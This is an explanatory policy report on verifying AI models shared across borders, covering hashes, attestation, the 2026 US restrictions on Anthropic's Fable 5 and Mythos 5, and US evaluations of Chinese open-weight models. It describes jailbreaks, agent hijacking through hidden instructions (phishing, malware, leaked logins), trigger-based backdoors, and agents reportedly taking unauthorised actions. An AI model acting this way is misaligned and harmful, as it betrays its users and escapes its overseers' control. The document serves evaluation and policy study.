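# Verifying AI models and training runs shared between states

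## What a state needs to know before it trusts a foreign model

Verifying an AI model between states means using technical checks to establish facts about the model, or about the computation that produced it, when one party makes a claim and a party in another country relies on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* adds the condition that the check should not weaken the system's security or expose its developer's secrets.

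Few states build the most capable models, so most need a way to judge foreign ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind such models at about ninety per cent. Almost every other state reaches them through the interfaces and cloud services of foreign companies. Governments now decide who may use a model mostly by nationality, alliance or case-by-case political approval. Technical checks would instead examine the model and the machines it runs on, but it is an open question how far they could replace the current criteria.

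### Three forms of sharing

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers a developer sets during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run and change the model, so the forms of sharing differ mainly in who holds the weights.

Under remote access, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and a foreign user sends requests over the internet and gets answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access or retire the model. Monitoring has already caught at least one state-sponsored operation. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations.

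With hosted weights, the developer installs the model in a data centre in the receiving state, on agreed terms. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, offers to help partner governments build domestic data centres, in coordination with the US government. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) counted 18 partnerships under this programme in June 2026 in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. About half involved Stargate, the company's data-centre project, and six dealt only with education. In its security statement for the programme, OpenAI reserves the right to approve every person who gains access to its models or systems, and promises to review the risks before installing each new model. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the partner state may not inspect or modify the underlying system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes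 a more equal version, in which a US-led group of allies trains a model together and then transfers the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member country. The paper compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to national power stations.

Anyone can download a model whose weights are published, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The receiving state gains a model that no foreign government can switch off, but the developer loses control over every copy. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model that proves hazardous, whereas users of an open model can easily disable its filters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes how the developer also loses sight of what people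 do with the model and cannot trace abuse to its source. Published weights may still carry legal conditions. The licence for Meta's Llama models, for example, prohibits most military applications (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

### What each side fears

The sharing state fears theft most, since a thief who copies the weights gets the product of an expensive training run for almost nothing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty specialists from industry, government and research to rank possible measures. The specialists ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells AI security services, a conflict of interest that they disclose. A partner with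 a legitimate copy could also train the safeguards out of it and use it for cyberattacks, or pass it on to a third state, and the developer might never find out. Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent in the American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed partly because people could copy and share software at almost no cost.

The receiving state also worries that the supplier's claims are false. A customer of a hosted service sees only answers, and *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that such a customer cannot know whether the provider is running the model it names. The provider might be running an altered version, or a cheaper model trained to imitate the original. Another worry is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a particular phrase or date. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026)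 reports, citing an earlier survey, that someone who tampers with the training data can plant harmful behaviour that standard tests do not detect.

A state could also lose access to a foreign model suddenly. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites this as a warning to middle powers. Abecassis and colleagues, who want such states to build a model jointly, add that a supplier state could do less visible harm by degrading the service without ending it, or by copying the sensitive data that users send. Hosting the computers domestically helps only partly. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their cloud services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an implicit admission that American law still reaches those services.

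Addressing one of these fears can worsen another. A developer guards against theft by sealing the weights and keeping an off switch, but the seal also stops the receiving state from searching for a backdoor, and the off switch makes sudden withdrawal possible. Much of the technical work on verification aims to let one side check something without gaining access to what the other side wants to protect.

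### A worked example and its vocabulary

Suppose a developer in country A lets country B host a model with 100 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 200 gigabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under three minutes.

The developer produced this file in a long series of training steps. In each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly so as to reduce it. The simplest rule is:

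new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient)

The gradient is a list of 100 billion numbers that gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the learning rate sets how far the weights shift. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A thousand checkpoints of this model would fill 200 terabytes, so a detailed record of a training run takes far more storage than the finished model.

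When the file arrives, B wants to know whether it is the right one. B can check with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash, often 32 bytes long. B computes the hash of the file it received and compares it with the hash that A's developer announced. Changing a single bit of the 200-gigabyte file produces an entirely different hash, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

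If the developer publishes the hash before handing over the file, it has committed to that file and cannot substitute another without B noticing. B has not yet learned anything about the contents. If the hidden data are short enough to guess, the developer adds a long random number to them before hashing, so that nobody can find them by trying candidates. The developer could commit to its training data and checkpoints in the same way, and later reveal only the pieces B asks to see.

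A hash does not show who published it, so the developer adds a digital signature. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It combines the secret key with the file's hash to make the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file.

The party that makes a claim is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. A's developer is the prover for claims about what the file contains, and B is the prover for claims about what has happened to the file since it arrived. Some methods let the prover keep its data private. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how the prover can run agreed code on its private data and show the verifier only the result, in a form that lets the verifier confirm that the prover used the right code and data.

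Every check depends on a root of trust, something the verifier trusts without checking. For the signature, B has to trust that the public key belongs to A's developer and that nobody has stolen the matching secret key. Attestation is a chip's signed report on its own hardware and software, and its root of trust is a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

### Four claims

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how broad goals for governing AI can become concrete claims that someone can check. Whether B and A can trust each other over this model breaks down into four questions.

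| Claim | Meaning in the example | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model that B runs is the one that A's developer described | A's developer |
| History | The developer trained it as declared | A's developer |
| Behaviour | It acts in use as it acted in tests | A's developer, or B if B has changed it |
| Custody | It runs only where and how the two sides agreed | B |

Identity is the easiest to check once B has the file, because B only has to compare two hashes. B can't do this under remote access, where it has no file to hash. The hash also depends on the exact bytes, so if B compresses each weight from two bytes to one to save memory, the hash changes completely, though the model may answer almost as before.

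*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that B can use a hash to confirm which checkpoint it has, but not to learn how the developer trained it. With some ordinary software, a buyer can rebuild the program from its source code and check that the result is identical. Outsiders cannot do this with a large model, so they depend on what the developer declares. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) sets out what a declaration could contain: the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, settings such as the batch size and random seed, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The developer signs the list and ties it to the hash of the finished file. The receiving state then knows who made the declaration and which file it concerns, but still has to trust that it is true. An intruder who controls the training environment could obtain a valid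 signature for a poisoned run.

B also needs to know how the model behaves. *Modelstamp* (2026), which describes a tool that checks model files before a program loads them, warns that a file that passes may still be unsafe to run. B can test the model directly, but tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, and a backdoor is designed not to activate on those. Inspecting the model's inner workings does not yet solve this problem, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current techniques cannot reliably verify them to another party. B also needs evidence that the test results came from the model in question. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes about blockchain records, a log that pairs a named model with a question and an answer does not prove that the model gave that answer.

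Custody is the hardest claim to put in checkable form, because it includes the claim that no second copy exists anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses confining the weights to a few known sites under very strong security that the other party can inspect. Protection that holds against the most capable states could take many years to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) shows what it involves, including an isolated network inside a single facility, a restriction to authorised software, and a limit on how fast data can leave. At a limit of one megabit per second, smuggling the 200-gigabyte file out over the network would take more than eighteen days.

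### Stages of maturity

The mechanisms that could support these claims range from everyday commercial tools to sketches. Four stages describe how far each has come:

- deployed: organisations use it routinely on real systems;
- piloted: real parties have tried it on a real system, for a limited time or purpose;
- shown in the laboratory: researchers have built it and measured how well it works, often on small models;
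- designed only: it exists as a proposal or specification.

How ready a mechanism is depends on the opponent it has to withstand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies already use attestation to keep customers' data apart, but that the gap between this and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chips is substantial, though narrowing. In the example, B controls the building where the chips are, so a check that is good enough for A's business customers may be unproven against B. Expert estimates of when hardware checks will work between states range from two years to never.

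### What alliance offers and what verification offers

Alliance is the more familiar basis for trust, and governments were relying on it in the summer of 2026. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

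A long relationship gives each side something to lose by cheating. Allies share intelligence, so A may learn of a theft in B that no instrument recorded. An injured party can also seek a remedy through the allies' treaties, contracts and courts. Trust of this kind also covers problems that nobody foresaw and wrote down as a claim. But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cautions that siding with a superpower does not assure a country of the best models in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, after decades of alliance with the United States, because Washington could still deny others the use of GPS.

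Verification offers evidence only about the particular model or training run examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines the verifiability of an agreement as the extent to which its parties can determine whether the others are complying. Verification appeals to rivals because it does not depend on good relations, and it can also expose a bad file from an ally. Matching hashes do not oblige A to keep supplying the model, and when A's developer releases a new version, B has to check again.

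## How the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by nationality

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the first American attempt to control exports of AI models. The rule dealt mainly with advanced chips and divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners faced few limits, most other countries could buy a capped amount of computing power, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a near-total ban. As Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes, the administration also proposed to extend export controls to model weights. These controls covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, unless their weights were published. A developer could send controlled weights to a company headquartered in a top-tier country without applying for a licence, so access depended largely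 on where the recipient was based. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

Thirteen months later, the same administration restricted two particular models, and this time it did not distinguish between allies and adversaries.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected companies and agencies use its models to find and fix software flaws. Access to the first Mythos model had been contentious since it appeared in April because of its hacking ability, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn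 on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, with criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner who is already in the United States, so it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

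A report by Amazon researchers about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, led to the restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration's position, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), was that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

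Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor, already known and discoverable by other public models. When it later tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also signed an open letter against the restrictions, and they too argued that the models were only an incremental advance on their rivals.

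According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials were also worried that Mythos had reached Anthropic partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. An internet address or payment card shows roughly where someone is, but the order barred a French engineer in California as much as one in Paris. Many people also use a model through another company's product, so the developer may not know who they are.

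It was also doubtful that the Commerce Department had the legal authority to impose the restriction. Export specialists told Reuters that users reach these models remotely and nothing physically leaves the country. Remote use of advanced chips raises a similar difficulty. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress called the order a significant new application of export-control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

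### Britain's request and the G7 talks

Britain spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article describes hospitals and financial firms losing tools they had built on Fable 5, but the model had been public for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. According to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), an American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because it would defeat the purpose of the restrictions.

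The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, on 15 June. Over dinner, representatives of several member countries suggested to Lutnick that a "trusted partners" scheme could restore access for allies. They argued that better models would help their countries defend themselves against cyberattacks from rivals such as China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory and says they produced no agreement. Two days later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, took up the idea with other leaders and with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), also from Bloomberg Government, reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against over-reliance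 on certain models and urged countries to diversify.

The diplomats had not settled whether the trusted partners would be countries or companies. Listing countries would have meant choosing partners by alliance, as the Diffusion Rule did, while listing companies would have required someone to vet each one. The United States soon adopted a list of organisations, which at first included only American ones.

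### Who regained which model

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, or to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. The annex covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

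Four days later he lifted the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which explicitly covers deemed exports.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US organisations, with their foreign staff |
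| 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of US organisations |

After 30 June, an informal arrangement replaced the formal order. Anthropic needed no licence to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner, but it kept the model to American organisations while it "coordinated" wider access with the government.

Accounts of what Anthropic conceded vary in detail. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks in the models and address them. Fortune (2026) reported that he publicly described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

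Anthropic's own account is the most specific. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company also made four commitments:

- to give designated government partners earlier access to the most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
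- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

None of the four concerns the nationality of users.

### Whether Anthropic introduced a nationality check

The order gave companies a reason to build a check on users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for assessing it. A revised Anthropic privacy policy that came to light on 16 June allowed the company to collect an image of a user's government identity document. PixelMind AI (2026), a little-known website, presented this as preparation for restoring access to users who proved they were American citizens.

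Events do not support that reading. The policy was due to take effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, and by then no export restriction remained for a citizenship check to enforce. A clause that lets a company collect identity documents also does not show that it sorts users by nationality, since companies collect such documents for other reasons, such as preventing fraud. Anthropic's account of the redeployment mentions no nationality check. Access to Mythos 5 came to depend on belonging to a listed organisation, and a foreigner who worked for one could use the model.

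### "Trusted partners" after June

In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, but they still did not get access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* concludes that allies will have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases. In the same article, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asks for strategic partners to be included in the process, so that countries apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them.

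Inside the United States, "trusted partner" came to mean a company with early access to a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners. It told the government who they were. Less than two weeks later, the administration approved a broad launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Membership was much sought after, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that people outside the government were confused about the programme.

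The administration and its critics disagree about whether the resulting framework is voluntary. The president's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any intention to create a mandatory licence for new models, and the administration calls the framework voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Center is a think tank critical of the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main and stronger complaint is that the administration has not published the framework, which was reportedly completed in early August, so neither a foreign government nor an American company can read the criteria it has to meet.

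### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models for dangerous capabilities, and developers give it access voluntarily. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks but did not receive version 5.1.

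Anthropic did not explain the decision. One possible reason is that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them, as Politico reported on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report and that the stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered models as new as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had come out on 22 September. It isn't clear whether the White House made the request before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

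A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, around the time of the Mythos 5.1 decision. The official's claim is consistent with that only if American testers had already finished with Astra. Evaluation inside a secure enclave could let British testers examine a model without seeing the developer's secrets, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to test first.

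On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give Britain early access. This is the latest reported position, and The Telegraph is its only source. According to Reuters' summary, carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to questions. The reported reversal would allow developers to share models with Britain but would not require them to. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article published on 13 October, lists as unknown whether the unpublished framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

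China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. The controls would not apply when foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order of 12 June cut off this kind of remote access.

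### Alliance as a test of trustworthiness

American officials wanted to keep the models away from people who would misuse them or pass them to an adversary. They could not directly identify those people, so they restricted access by nationality. If the report about the South Korean provider is right, officials distrusted a company from a treaty ally, which suggests that alliance is a poor guide to whom they can trust. The restriction also excluded people whom the government had no particular reason to suspect. Chatham House points out that the order shut out foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Two weeks later Lutnick readmitted many of those employees, as far as is known without examining them individually.

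Nationality had even less to do with the jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same prompts as a foreign one. The best defence of the order is that nationality gives some indication of whom the United States can investigate and prosecute. It can do both far more easily to people on its own territory than to a foreign intelligence service, and a government that fears an imminent leak may prefer a crude restriction to none. This argument supports restricting access from abroad, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States had to lose access too.

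Excluding allies also means losing what their testers could learn. In April, the British institute found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network, which it did in three of ten attempts. In August, the institute's testers caught agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions. Both findings required skilled people with access to the models, and a hash or an attestation would not have revealed them. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers the institute more capable overall than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Chatham House argues that keeping allied institutes out weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis.

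Allied governments can also act when something goes wrong. If the South Korean company had passed on its access, Washington could have asked Seoul to investigate, whereas a technical check can at most detect the problem. But in June such remedies protected only the supplier. Britain lost access even though it is an ally, and could only ask for it back. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects more such restrictions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, warns that each unpredictable pause pushes governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good.

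An alliance therefore seems more useful for learning about models and responding to a breach than for deciding which users to admit. Even for the first two purposes, it gives the weaker partner little protection against its supplier.

### What a technical check could have settled

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence rather than "institutional faith". In the June dispute, such evidence could have helped most with custody, the claim that a model runs only where and how the parties agreed. Users reached Mythos 5 remotely, so what mattered in practice was which organisations could send it requests. Each listed organisation could have signed its requests with a secret key. Anthropic could have logged them and published a hash of the log every day, so that it could not later change the log without detection. Government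 inspectors could then have confirmed that every logged request came from an approved organisation, though they would still have needed assurance that the log was complete. A valid signature also would not show which person sent a request or where the answers went, which was the worry about the South Korean provider.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. An outsider could also have confirmed that the version on sale from 1 July was the one CAISI had tested, using a signed hash of the model and its classifier, backed by attestation from the machines running them. However, nobody publicly doubted that it was the same version, and nobody disputed the model's training history.

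The dispute was about behaviour, and specifically about whether someone could get around the safeguards. A test can answer that question for a known technique. Anthropic found that its new classifier blocks the Amazon method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Even so, an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a one per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be:

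1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Anthropic also says that any output that gets past its safeguards is not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, no check could have shown that Fable 5 couldn't be jailbroken.

The two sides could still have agreed on how serious a jailbreak is. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, and a government laboratory could repeat that comparison. The draft leaves open what score would justify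 cutting off a model, and whether allies should lose access along with everyone else.

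## How the US government tested DeepSeek's models

Only Anthropic held the weights of Fable 5, so the US government depended on the company for access. When a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign government can test the model on its own computers without asking the developer. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to do this with Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had become popular worldwide that January.

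### The September 2025 evaluation

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 public and private benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. The largest gap was in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

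CAISI also tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out a task. It measured how often they could be hijacked, which happens when an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a message or a web page, to divert it from what its user asked for. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than those built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

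CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. The security news site i-HLS reports that this test used 190 questions and that the pattern held in both English and Chinese.

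Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the evaluation political in October 2025 and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. CAISI works for a government that wants American models to win, and some of its choices favoured them. The political test looked only for Chinese narratives, so it could not show whether American models repeat American ones. But the choice of comparison models cannot easily explain such large gaps in the hijacking and jailbreak results, and anyone with enough chips can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

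The cost comparison held up less well. CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. The advantage had mostly reversed by the following spring, when CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

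### How far behind a model is

For V4 Pro, CAISI estimated a single ability score for each model from its results on many tasks, much as an examiner might compare students who answered questions of varying difficulty. It assumed that:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's published scale, a model's odds of success rise about tenfold for every 400 extra points. The American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has roughly fourteen times the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

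CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs between programming languages. Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, which answers the suspicion that it picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It still had to choose how to weight the five subjects, and it counted them equally.

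### The GLM and Kimi evaluations

The fullest evaluation of 2026 is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Beijing company, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these better than other open-weight models but less well than closed American ones. DeepSeek's poor result the year before was therefore not a reliable indication of how Chinese models perform in general.

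Whether GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests depended on how CAISI posed them. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks with no openly malicious purpose that involved building working attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Testing with only the first set would have made its safeguards look much stronger.

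CAISI also tested the American models under somewhat different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers but used the American models through their developers' services, with the developers' additional filters switched on for the safety tests. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. Its approach is still reasonable for published weights, since users can run them without filters and can also remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimates that removing refusals from Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

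The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot AI had published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. As a result, they based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark, and the score has a wider margin of error than those of other models. The secure enclave pilot by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic is an attempt to let testers do more without receiving the weights.

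CAISI's newest evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model, dated 17 September, covers the hacking ability of GLM-5.3. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but others can check their claims. Japan's AI safety institute published its own test on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). UK AISI and CAISI had independently found GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. A state that trusts neither the US nor China can therefore compare several results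 or produce its own.

### Behaviour that appears only under some conditions

All these tests measure how a model responds to the prompts testers chose. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Testers who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

The security company CrowdStrike reported a subtler case in November 2025. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software and found serious security flaws in 19 per cent of the results. When the prompt added that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this, and suggested it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The flaws would be equally harmful to a user in a receiving state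 whether or not they were intended. The House committees warn that Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

CrowdStrike knew which topics to try, but a deliberate backdoor could respond to a phrase that nobody would think of. Suppose a model reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the trigger is a particular sequence of three units. There are 10¹⁵ such sequences. A tester checking a million every second would need more than thirty years to try them all, or about three million years if the trigger were four units long.

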